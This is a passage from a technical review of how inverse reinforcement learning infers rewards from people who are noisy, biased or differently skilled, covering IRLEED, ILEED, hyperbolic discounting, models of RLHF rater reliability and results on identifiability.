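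IRLEED looks for the values that make all the demonstrations most probable. Let f̃ᵢ be the average discounted total of each feature in person i's demonstrations, and f̄ᵢ the total that the model predicts for that person. The gradients of the log-likelihood L, which give the direction in which to adjust each unknown, are

∇θ L = Σ βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

∇εᵢ L = βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

∂L/∂βᵢ = (θ + εᵢ) · (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)

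All three gradients depend on the difference between observed and predicted behaviour. The first adds up these differences over everyone, counting people with a high βᵢ more, and adjusts the shared weights. If a driver crosses busy areas more often than predicted, the second raises the weight on busy areas in that driver's own bias. The third raises βᵢ if the driver's demonstrations earn a higher return than predicted under the reward the driver seems to pursue, and lowers it if they earn a lower one.

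Standard inverse reinforcement learning fits one reward to the pooled demonstrations. Beliaev and Pedarsani show that the resulting policy matches the demonstrators' average features, so its return equals their average return when each contributes the same number of trajectories. To test whether IRLEED could do better, they simulated gridworlds with five demonstrators, each giving 40 trajectories. They ran 100 random seeds for each of 121 combinations of 11 noise levels and 11 bias sizes. Policies based on IRLEED's reward performed 30.3% better on average than those from standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The improvement was especially clear when the demonstrators had large biases and little noise.

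However, the simulated biases suited the method. Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each one independently from a normal distribution centred on zero, so the biases of different demonstrators tended to cancel out.

"Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators" also tests its method, IRLEED, on two Atari games, using recordings of a trained program and of skilled human players. It builds IRLEED on IQ, a method that learns action values from which both a reward and a policy can be derived.

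| Demonstrations | Game | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | Space Invaders | 754 | 768 |
| Program and people | Space Invaders | 755 | 910 |
| Program only | Qbert | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Program and people | Qbert | 8,182 | 9,336 |

On the combined data, IRLEED scored on average 17% higher than IQ and 41% higher than ILEED, the imitation method from *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022). Each score is an average over only five seeds.

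In the recordings, the human players scored higher than the program in both games, but their data were harder to use because they came from screenshots of web browsers, with different colours and a different frame rate. IRLEED's personal parameters probably absorbed this mismatch. That is useful, but it means that a low βᵢ or a large εᵢ need not reflect a lack of skill, or anything else about the player. The scores reported for IRLEED measure how well the learned policy plays, and Beliaev and Pedarsani did not examine the recovered rewards outside the gridworlds.

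### Which parts of the model the data determine

Person i's behaviour depends only on the vector uᵢ = βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), where θ + εᵢ are the person's weights. With k features, unlimited demonstrations from N people can at best determine the N vectors uᵢ, which contain kN numbers. The model has k unknowns in θ, kN in the biases εᵢ and N in the coefficients βᵢ, so k + N degrees of freedom remain undetermined. With two features and 25 people, the model has 77 unknowns and the data determine at most 50 numbers.

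An observer can choose any θ and any positive values of βᵢ, and then set εᵢ = uᵢ/βᵢ − θ to reproduce everyone's behaviour exactly. The gradients don't narrow the choice of θ, because all three are zero whenever the predicted features match the observed ones for every person.

One possible solution is θ = 0, in which case everyone has a private reward and there is no shared reward left to learn. Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that nothing in the likelihood prevents this, so they penalize the square of each person's bias in the neural-network version of IRLEED. In the gridworlds, they let θ converge before adjusting the biases and noise levels, and repeated this twice. Because the likelihood is flat in many directions, the result can depend on the starting values and the order of these steps.

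The penalty does not fix the scale, so the observer still needs a convention for it. Doubling every βᵢ and halving θ and every εᵢ cuts the penalty to a quarter without changing behaviour.

Suppose that every βᵢ is 1. The best θ is then the one that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between θ and the vectors uᵢ, and this is their average:

θ = (u₁ + … + u_N)/N = true θ + average of the true biases

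The penalty acts like a normal population distribution for the biases, centred on zero. The spread of the biases can be estimated from the data, but whether their centre is zero cannot be tested, because adding the same amount to everyone's bias and subtracting it from θ leaves everyone's predicted behaviour unchanged.

Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true θ is one of many values that maximize the likelihood. They give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true θ or estimates it better than standard inverse reinforcement learning does. IRLEED also returns a single estimate instead of a posterior, so a user would not see that other values of θ fit equally well.

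### A bias that everyone shares

Suppose 25 people steer a robot, and the observer wants to know how much weight they give to avoiding busy areas. Every βᵢ is 1, and each person has given enough demonstrations to determine uᵢ. Their personal biases on this weight are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average then has a standard error of 0.5/√25 = 0.1, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.2.

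Now suppose that all of them are also using an outdated map that makes busy areas look quieter than they are, which lowers everyone's apparent weight by 0.3. The average is now off by 0.3, or three standard errors. Adding people makes this worse:

| Number of people | Standard error | Shared bias in standard errors | How often a 95% interval contains the true weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 1.3 | 73% |
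| 25 | 0.10 | 3 | 15% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 6 | practically never |

The observer could not detect the problem from the demonstrations, because the spread between people is 0.5 with or without the outdated map. Adding more people narrows the interval around the wrong value.

An observer who suspects a shared bias can include it as another unknown. If its prior is normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the posterior standard deviation of the weight for 25 people is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. The 95% interval is then about ±0.6 and contains the true weight in the example. Even with unlimited demonstrators, the standard deviation would not fall below 0.3. The 0.3 comes entirely from the prior, so the observer has to know something about how people make mistakes in this situation.

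### Carelessness that depends on the situation

The same person may be reliable in one situation and careless in another. ILEED models this by giving each person an expertise level in each state. It represents the skills a state requires and the person's aptitudes as matching lists of numbers, then converts their combined score into a level ρ between 0 and 1. The person follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise chooses an action uniformly at random. ILEED learns a policy rather than a reward, but like methods that infer rewards, it has to separate the common goal from individual carelessness.

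Suppose a state offers two actions, A and B. One person takes A 80% of the time and another takes it 65% of the time. The best policy may be to take A 80% of the time, with expertise levels of 1 and 0.5, or to always take A, with levels of 0.6 and 0.3. Both versions predict the same choices, so the observer can't tell how expert either person is, only that the first is twice as expert as the second.

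Beliaev and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the best policy if it knows the true skill requirements of every state and these overlap enough. A person's expertise in one state then limits what it can be in others, so the model cannot make a wrong policy fit the demonstrations by lowering everyone's expertise in one state. In practice, however, the method has to learn the requirements from the same demonstrations.

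Modelling individuals helped most when good demonstrators were rare. In one simulated task with obstacles, when only one of ten demonstrators was competent, ILEED scored 0.91 and plain imitation scored 0.18. On chess endgames, ILEED estimated the expertise of five groups of players without access to their ratings and ranked the groups correctly, although the estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

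In these experiments, letting expertise vary by state improved the results only when the researchers built a task from three parts that needed different skills, with three demonstrators who were each expert in one part. When the demonstrators acted almost at random in the other two parts, ILEED scored 0.70 and the best single demonstrator scored 0.44. When all three were good at everything, ILEED scored 0.89, slightly below their 0.94.

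Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, lets rationality vary by state in reward inference, replacing the constant β with a function β(s). Both β(s) and the cost of a state are weighted sums of the state's features, and the probability of a trajectory depends on the sum of their product over the states visited. With data from only one person, the cost weights and rationality weights can be swapped without changing any probability, so the observer can't tell them apart. Lerner therefore assumes that several people share the same costs but differ in rationality. The only result is from a small preliminary gridworld test in which the simulated agents followed the model. Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data.

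Even observing several people does not fully solve the problem if β(s) can take any form. For example, Anna and Ben might choose between a safe and a risky road by day and by night. The log-odds that Anna takes the safe road are 2 by day and 1 by night, and Ben's are 3 at both times. If the risk is equally serious day and night, Anna becomes half as careful after dark and Ben stays the same. If the risk is half as serious at night, Anna stays the same and Ben becomes twice as careful. The data show that Anna's care falls by half relative to Ben's, but not whether people in general are more careless at night or have less to fear.

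### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann rule treats each choice as independent, so a person who makes a mistake today is no more likely to make it again tomorrow. In practice, people tend to repeat their mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who has taken route A for four days although route B is better. If the observer knows the reward, the Boltzmann rule still predicts route B on the fifth day.

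Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign each whole policy π a probability proportional to exp(β J(π)), where J(π) is its expected total reward. The commuter keeps to one policy, so each observed trip is evidence about the next. After four days on route A, the model predicts route A again. They chose a starting distribution over policies that favours nearly deterministic ones, because past actions then predict later actions better. Since there are far too many policies to list, they trained a neural network that produces a different policy for each setting of a few random numbers. Watching someone act narrows down the settings that could describe that person.

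They tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soup together. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann rule predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy distribution predicted them almost as well as a model that had learned from many other human games, even though it adapted to each player within a single game of less than three minutes. Programs trained with the policy distribution also cooperated better with a simulated human partner than programs trained with the Boltzmann rule.

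The reward was known throughout, and Laidlaw and Dragan leave reward inference to future work. They argue that a model that cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known cannot lead to the correct reward when the reward is unknown. This is too strong, because a model that predicts actions badly may still rank the candidate rewards correctly. But consistent errors do change how much the observer should learn from repetition.

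Suppose the observer initially gives each route a 50% probability of being better. Under the Boltzmann rule, the commuter chooses independently each day and takes the better route 88% of the time. After four days on route A, the probability that A is better is 99.97%. But if the commuter chose a route once, with the same 88% chance of picking the better one, and has followed it out of habit ever since, the four days reflect only one choice. The probability that A is better is then 88%, and further days on route A don't change it.

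Four commuters who each formed their habit independently would bring the probability back to 99.97%. If all four had followed the same faulty navigation app, they would again provide only as much evidence as one commuter. An observer who allows for habits therefore learns more from new people and new situations than from more days of the same commute.

### Raters who judge language models

The largest datasets from many people come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of answers from a language model. A common model gives each rater j a coefficient βⱼ, so that the rater prefers the first answer with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βⱼ(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics behind the method, notes that one number per rater is restrictive, since the same person may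 judge answers reliably for some kinds of prompt and poorly for others.

The survey also describes methods that choose which rater to ask. The most consistent rater is not always the most informative. Under the formula above, one comparison gives β²p(1 − p) of information about r₁ − r₂, where p is the probability of preferring the first answer. If the true difference is 1, a rater with a β of 2 gives about seven times as much information as one with a β of 0.5. A rater with a β of 10 gives less than either. This rater almost always picks the better answer, so the choice shows which answer is better but hardly anything about the size of the difference.

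In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) infer the reward together with a rationality coefficient that depends on the rater's background. The coefficient is a weighted sum of characteristics such as age and education, and it can be negative for raters who tend to prefer the worse answer. To fix the scale, they set the weight of one term to 1, which works only if that term isn't a combination of the others.

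Their method gives a confidence interval for each reward. The interval is wider than it would be if the observer knew everyone's rationality, so it accounts for that uncertainty in a similar way to marginalizing. In simulations with 200 to 600 comparisons and raters who all followed the assumed model, intervals meant to contain the true reward 95% of the time did so in 92% to 95% of cases.

Liu and colleagues then analysed 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 raters from 75 countries. They found higher rationality among raters aged 55 to 64 and among those somewhat familiar with language models, and lower rationality among those unsure whether they had used one. These estimates assume that all raters share one reward, so a group that reliably prefers a different kind of answer would get a lower rationality estimate.

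Methods that estimate reliability from agreement rely on the same assumption. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has one true answer: the first response is better, the second is better, or they are tied. For each rater, their method keeps a table of how likely the rater is to give each answer, depending on which answer is true. It alternates between using the tables to estimate the probability that each answer is true and using those probabilities to update the tables. When training the language model, the method gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree.

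A rater who is right 95% of the time might prefer one response while two raters who are right 60% of the time prefer the other. Ignoring ties and starting from even odds, the odds in favour of the first rater's choice are 19 × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8 to 1, although a majority vote would go the other way. But a method that weights raters by accuracy has to learn these accuracies from the same votes. If four raters out of five always favour the longer response, their agreement makes them look reliable and makes the fifth, who judges by content, look unreliable. Huang and colleagues say that the true answer in their model is a statistical summary of diverse judgments, not an objectively correct answer.

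Some differences between raters are only in how they use a scale. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) starts from a finished reward model and gives each rater a slope and an offset that convert its rewards into that person's scores from 0 to 100. It partly pools these values with the population average, using the weighting described at the start of this section. For 1,394 PRISM raters, the typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one conversion for everyone, 23.7 with a separate conversion for each person, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Partial pooling made predictions worse for some of the other language models that Raj tried as the basis of the reward model.

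If every slope is positive, a conversion of this kind keeps any two answers in the same order, so it cannot correct a reward model that ranks them wrongly. Raj also found that characteristics such as age, region and education explained very little of how raters' scales differed. Raj's slopes and offsets differ from the rationality that Liu and colleagues estimate, but the result suggests that a rater's background is a poor substitute for data on the individual.

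*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) questions whether even one person has a stable preference to recover. It points out that combining many labels recovers the intended preference only if disagreement is random noise around a fixed target. A rater's judgment may instead shift with their state and with what they have already seen, and the datasets usually record neither. If a long session shifts many raters in the same direction, it creates another shared bias that hiring more raters for equally long sessions would not remove.

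## Inferring which bias the demonstrator has

People often make systematic mistakes that a noise level can't describe, such as giving in to temptation or acting on outdated information. An observer can model such a bias by changing the equation the demonstrator plans with, and then infer the bias's type and strength along with β and the reward.

### Writing a bias into the planning equation

An unbiased demonstrator's action values satisfy the Bellman equation, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, b)]. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, produce a range of biases by changing one part of this equation at a time:

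| Bias | Change to the equation | Unbiased setting |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Ignore rewards after h steps | very large h |
| Illusion of control | Raise each outcome's probability to the power n, then rescale | n = 1 |
| Optimism or pessimism | Multiply each outcome's probability by exp(ω × its value), then rescale | ω = 0 |
| Loss aversion | Compress gains and losses logarithmically and multiply losses by c | none |

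For a short horizon, the values depend on how many steps the demonstrator still looks ahead:

Q_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q_{h−1}(s′, b)], with Q₀ = 0

If the demonstrator has false beliefs about how the world works, the believed transition probabilities P̂ replace the true ones:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, b)

In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) study a person who judges a robot's behaviour while misunderstanding what its actions do. A demonstrator can also be wrong about a fact, such as whether a shop is open. The observer then averages the action values over the states the demonstrator considers possible, weighted by the probabilities the demonstrator assigns them.

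A person with hyperbolic discounting multiplies the value of a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the bias. This weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. With k = 1, the $110 is worth $55 today, so the person takes the $100. If both dates are 30 days later, the same person prefers to wait for the $110, but they switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives.

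Someone whose preferences change like this needs a view of what they will do later. Evans and colleagues write the value of an action d steps in the future as

Q_d(s, a) = R(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[Q_{d+1}(s′, a′)]

A naive demonstrator expects to choose the next action a′ using Q_{d+1}, the values as judged today, while a sophisticated one expects to use Q₀, the values that will apply at the time of the choice. Both actually choose with Q₀, so only the sophisticated demonstrator predicts their own behaviour correctly.

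In each case, the observer puts the distorted values into the Boltzmann rule. With m for the type of bias (including "none") and κ for its strength, the joint posterior is

p(R, m, κ, β | D) ∝ p(D | R, m, κ, β) p(R) p(m) p(κ | m) p(β)

The observer chooses the list of types and where each bias enters the equation. According to the Alignment Forum post *What are biases, anyway?*, there are many ways to build toy agents with biases, and none seems universal, because people use "bias" for formally different things.

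### A temptation on the way to lunch

Evans and colleagues tested joint inference on a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice starts along the shortest path to the café, but when she passes a donut store on the way, she stops there and eats donuts. Neither preference easily explains this, because the other donut store was closer if she wanted donuts, and she should have kept walking if she wanted the café.

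Naive hyperbolic discounting explains why Alice sets out for the café but stops at the second donut store. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose donuts are worth 10 and then −4, the café is worth 4 and then 12, and the discount rate k is 1. At the start, the first donut store is four steps away, the second is five and the café is seven. The discounted values are 1.33 for the first store, 1.10 for the second and 1.83 for the café, so Alice heads for the café. One step from the second store, donuts are worth 3.67 and the café 3.40, so she goes in for donuts.

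Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route will end in donuts, worth 1.10 to her now. A nine-step detour that stays away from both stores gets her to the café and is worth 1.49, more than the nearby donut store, so she takes the detour.

An observer can work backwards from Alice's route. If the café's later reward were below 7.5 in this example, Alice would have gone straight to the first donut store. If it were above 13.3, she would have resisted the donuts. Evans and colleagues found this pattern in their posterior, where either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is naive and likes the café more than donuts, but not much more.

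Their full model infers the rewards, the person's beliefs about which shops are open, the type of discounting (none, naive or sophisticated), k and β. Each has an independent uniform prior over a limited range. The researchers divided the continuous quantities into a grid and computed the posterior exactly. With the noodle shop closed, the model also gave another explanation for Beth's route, in which she wanted noodles, didn't know the shop was closed and settled for the café when she got there.

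To check whether these inferences were sensible, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had already gone to the café twice. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation for Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best for Beth's.

In the second experiment, people had no such background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice and 40 for Beth. The model and the people agreed on the three leading explanations in both cases. False beliefs and ordinary preferences, such as liking the second donut store better, ranked above temptation. Temptation explains the behavior only for a narrow range of rewards, as in the calculation above, which lowers its posterior probability.

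In the third experiment, the walker chose donuts twice and took the detour to the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. The joint model gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café, and a higher probability when the prior made high noise less likely. Of 50 people, 54% also judged that the walker preferred the café (reported 95% interval ±7 points).

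This interval includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people infer a preference for something other than donuts. It does count against the view that people simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, because then nearly everyone should have answered donuts. Since the walker was fictional, agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences are plausible, not that they identify true preferences. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

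### When a bias makes behaviour more informative

A bias can make the reward easier to infer, because an optimal demonstrator often does the same thing under many different rewards, while a biased one may not. In one of Chan and colleagues' gridworlds, a large reward lies behind a hole in the ice and a smaller reward is nearby. The optimal demonstrator always takes the detour to the large reward, whether the small one is worth 1 or 0. A demonstrator who looks only five steps ahead goes for the small reward if it is worth anything, so an observer who knows about the short horizon can tell which value it has.

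Chan and colleagues measured this by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the posterior gives to the true reward. In a driving simulation, there were four possible rewards, so guessing gives a loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The simulated driver wanted to merge into traffic and planned a limited number of steps ahead:

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Equivalent probability of the true reward |
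|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged the same way under all four rewards, and the observer learned almost nothing. Drivers with shorter horizons left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

The result also held in 20 randomly generated environments with 64 possible rewards each. With enough data, every bias except loss aversion made the demonstrator more informative than an optimal demonstrator for at least one strength of the bias. Optimism was best, at ω = 3.16. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

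Boltzmann noise can help for the same reason. Chan and colleagues prove that in some one-step choices, the exact choice probabilities of a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator identify the true reward, while optimal behaviour gives no information about it. If A is better than B under every candidate reward, an optimal demonstrator always picks A, but a noisy one picks B more often when the difference in reward is small. This works only if β is known, because the choices reveal only the product of β and the reward.

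The observer in these experiments knew the type and strength of the bias, so the results are an upper limit on what joint inference could achieve. When the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality with β at 10, inference could be worse than none, giving the true reward less probability than the prior did. For example, a near-sighted demonstrator may go to a small reward because a larger one is beyond their horizon. This observer takes the choice as evidence that the larger reward isn't worth much more.

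In many cases, an observer who assumed the correct type of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did an observer who confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a heavy discount. However, these comparisons used a fixed β, and Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β recovers part of the loss for some biases. The comparisons also used only simulated demonstrators with one bias each.

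### Signatures that noise cannot imitate

Joint inference can detect a bias only if the bias changes behaviour in a way that the noise level and the reward cannot reproduce. Under the Boltzmann rule, a demonstrator chooses the best action in a situation most often, for any positive β. So if the observer knows which action is best, a demonstrator who reliably prefers a worse one must have some flaw other than noise.

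A preference reversal is a sign of non-exponential discounting even if the reward is unknown. An exponential discounter who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow must have a daily discount factor below 0.91, and will therefore also prefer $100 on day 30 to $110 on day 31. No exponential discount factor reverses that preference, and noise can only bring both choices closer to an even split.

A short planning horizon can also be inferred when the demonstrator chooses more reliably near the goal than far from it. At the start of the three-by-three grid, the near-sighted demonstrator has no preference between stepping down and bumping into either of two walls, but from the tile below the goal they go straight to it. Suppose that in 12 visits to the start they step down 4 times and bump into a wall 8 times, and that in 12 visits to the tile below the goal they always step up. These choices are about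 80 times more probable under the short horizon with β at 3 than under full planning with its best-fitting β of 1.8. An observer who initially gave the short horizon a 10% probability would now give it at least 90%.

That comparison assumed the reward was known. If the starting tile gave a small reward of 0.73 each time the demonstrator stayed there, a full planner would also be indifferent between stepping down and bumping into a wall, and would fit the data almost exactly as well as the near-sighted one. Choices at other distant tiles could help tell the two planners apart, because a bonus on the starting tile would not explain hesitation elsewhere.

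In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) tested how well a more flexible model can imitate a bias. Their simulated driver considers only some of the objects on the road when planning and tends to overlook ice. They fitted its 100 drives with a standard model that sees everything but has an adjustable β, a rate of random actions, a discount factor and an extra reward for driving on ice. Even the best fit was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes missed the goal. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The researchers picked this one scenario to show the failure, and their extra reward had only a few adjustable parts.

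The same study shows that a demonstrator can have a bias that hardly affects their behavior. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover these tendencies from 125 drives each. They recovered them well for ice and cones but not for parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, so the importance of seeing the cars outweighed the drivers' tendency to overlook them.

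In other environments, the signature never shows:

- A short horizon has no effect if every relevant reward lies within it.
- Optimism and the illusion of control, as Chan and colleagues define them, need uncertain outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1 keeps that probability after any rescaling.
- Hyperbolic discounting looks like exponential discounting if the observer sees only one choice between a sooner and a later reward.
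- A false belief that a shop is open has no effect on someone who doesn't want to go there.

Loss aversion is even harder to infer. Chan and colleagues model it by replacing each reward r with a distorted reward f(r), and the demonstrator then plans normally. A biased demonstrator with reward r therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased one with reward f(r) in every environment. To infer this kind of risk attitude, the observer needs outside information about r, such as the sums of money at stake.

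People may not even agree on what counts as the bias. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, another Alignment Forum post, describes a person who bids more for chocolate when the label calls it "sweet". The person would make the same bids if the word distorted their judgement, if they simply valued that chocolate more, or if the description really made the chocolate more enjoyable, in which case the higher bid wouldn't be a mistake.

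Choices that look random can also have reasons behind them. Economists infer preferences with closely related models, called dynamic discrete choice models. These treat choices as optimal and attribute their apparent randomness to information that the person has and the observer lacks (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). For example, Alice may have walked past the first donut store because she could see a queue that the observer couldn't.

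### What hyperbolic discounting leaves open

An observer who knows that the demonstrator discounts hyperbolically, and knows k, may still be unable to infer the reward precisely enough to tell what would be best for the demonstrator in the long run. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that this is true even with unlimited data.

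Skalse and Abate use the example of a gym. A person first decides whether to buy a membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0. After buying it, the person can either go home or exercise, which has a reward of −16 and leads to benefits worth 30. With k = 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so a naive person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy the membership. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

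Now take a second reward function, in which buying the membership is worth +1, exercising is worth −1 and its benefits are worth nothing. For a naive person with the same k, buying is again worth 1 and exercising at the gym is again worth −1. The Boltzmann probabilities are therefore identical at both decisions, for any β:

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | +1 |
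| Exercise | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of buying, at the outset | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best plan without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

A helpful assistant would encourage the person to exercise under the first reward and leave them alone under the second. A person with exponential discounting would behave the same way under the second reward, so the observer cannot tell from these choices whether the person is biased.

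Skalse and Abate show that a naive or sophisticated demonstrator's choices determine the reward only up to a shift that adds the same amount to all the action values in a state. An exponential discounter's reward is just as ambiguous, but this matters little if the observer plans with the same discount factor, because all the rewards that fit the choices lead to the same optimal policy. When the demonstrator discounts hyperbolically, the observer still wants the policy that is optimal under exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that for every reward there is another that fits the behaviour equally well but leads to a different optimal policy by that standard. This holds in nearly every environment in which episodes end, unless the two kinds of discounting discount the first step of delay equally.

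The result assumes that any step can have any reward. Evans and colleagues avoided much of the ambiguity by assigning rewards to restaurants but not to the walk itself. In the gym example, knowing that nobody enjoys paying for a membership would be enough to resolve it. But such restrictions are assumptions and may be wrong. One of the explanations that people rated for Beth's route was that she wanted a long walk, which would mean the walk itself had a reward.

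### Options, teaching and planning budgets

The same approach works for unknowns that are not biases in the usual sense, such as the choice set, which is the set of options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper pack. An observer who assumes the shopper saw both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging.

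Suppose the observer starts out thinking the shopper is equally likely to prefer either pack, and assumes that shoppers pick the one they prefer 95% of the time. After the shopper buys the flashy pack, the observer is 95% confident that the shopper prefers it. If the observer allows a 40% chance that the shopper saw only the flashy pack, that confidence falls to 69%.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm from assuming the wrong choice set, but did not infer the set. The errors cancel out on average if the person would choose the same option from their actual set and the assumed one, and each set is equally likely to be mistaken for the other. The harm is worst when the person's set lacks the best option and each set contains options that the other lacks. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that stopped elsewhere would have avoided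 lava. The observer assumed that the person had rejected the safer route and inferred a badly wrong reward.

Demonstrators may also be teaching instead of simply doing the task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who chooses a trajectory j with probability proportional to p(R | j)^α, where p(R | j) is the probability a learner would assign to the true reward R after watching j, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories. In one experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some carrying a penalty. Those asked to show the task to someone else revisited tiles an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing it. The people showing the task looped back to signal which colours were safe.

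Such loops look like mistakes to an observer who expects efficient routes. But Ho and colleagues found that the teaching model explained the teachers' routes better than a noisy planner did, even when they fitted the planner's noise level to those routes, so teaching can be distinguished from noisy planning. Mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour did little harm here, because a standard algorithm learned the reward better from the teachers than from people who were not teaching.

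A planning budget replaces the fixed horizon with an unknown amount of computation. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) describes an observer that infers the budget while inferring navigation goals, interpreting what people meant by their words or predicting chess moves. The budget models matched or outperformed Boltzmann models in all three tasks. The inferred budgets also correlated with the players' skill and task difficulty, which suggests that they measure something real about the person.

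### Joint inference in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods apply these ideas to richer behaviour but often infer the bias with the reward already known. Banerjee and colleagues do this for attention and leave joint inference to future work. The method in *More Than Irrational* (2025) estimates both how quickly a person's memory decays and the mistaken beliefs that result. It updates both estimates as the person acts, and the researchers tested it on simulated users in a T-shaped maze.

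Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, infer a reward and a planning depth from real people's behavior. Their method, SC-AIRL, trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of the rewards after that. A separate network weights the policies according to the situation, so the model can represent a person who looks far ahead on an empty road but only a few steps ahead in traffic.

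The researchers used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. They measured how often each method's most probable action was the one the person took:

| Method | Street | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward inference | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| SC-AIRL, one mix of depths per episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, depth varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
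| Plain imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the depth vary clearly improved the predictions. It is less clear whether it improved the inferred reward, because nobody knows the participants' true rewards. SC-AIRL's rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 on the street and 0.86 on the highway. Two training runs of SC-AIRL correlated with each other only slightly more, at about 0.80 and 0.87. The more realistic planner therefore seems to have changed the predicted behaviour much more than the inferred reward.

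SC-AIRL also doesn't compute a joint posterior. It learns the reward while giving all depths equal weight, then estimates which depth applies where. Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that this predicted actions better than training both together, but it means the method never uses its estimates of a person's foresight to correct the reward. The depth estimates are uncertain. On the highway, the estimated change in depth near another car was only weakly reproducible between training runs, with a reliability of 0.17 to 0.28.

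Most of this research also assumes that a person's bias stays the same. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, earlier methods that infer people's suboptimality, including that of Evans and colleagues, treat the person's policy as fixed over time. Someone who gives in to donuts twice and then takes the detour may have been naive on the first two days and learned from it. A model with a single type for all three days has to attribute the change in behavior to something else.

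## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from irrationality

An observer who lists possible biases in advance will misjudge a demonstrator whose bias is missing from the list. Learning the bias from behaviour could avoid this, but it requires further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Without those assumptions, every reward function remains possible however much behaviour the observer sees, because some form of irrationality would turn it into exactly that behaviour.

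### Planners and rewards

A demonstrator's policy π gives the action they take in every state. Armstrong and Mindermann explain the policy with a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into the policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Real observers see only part of a person's behaviour. To set that difficulty aside, Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works. This observer would learn nothing more by watching the demonstrator and only has to choose among the compatible pairs.

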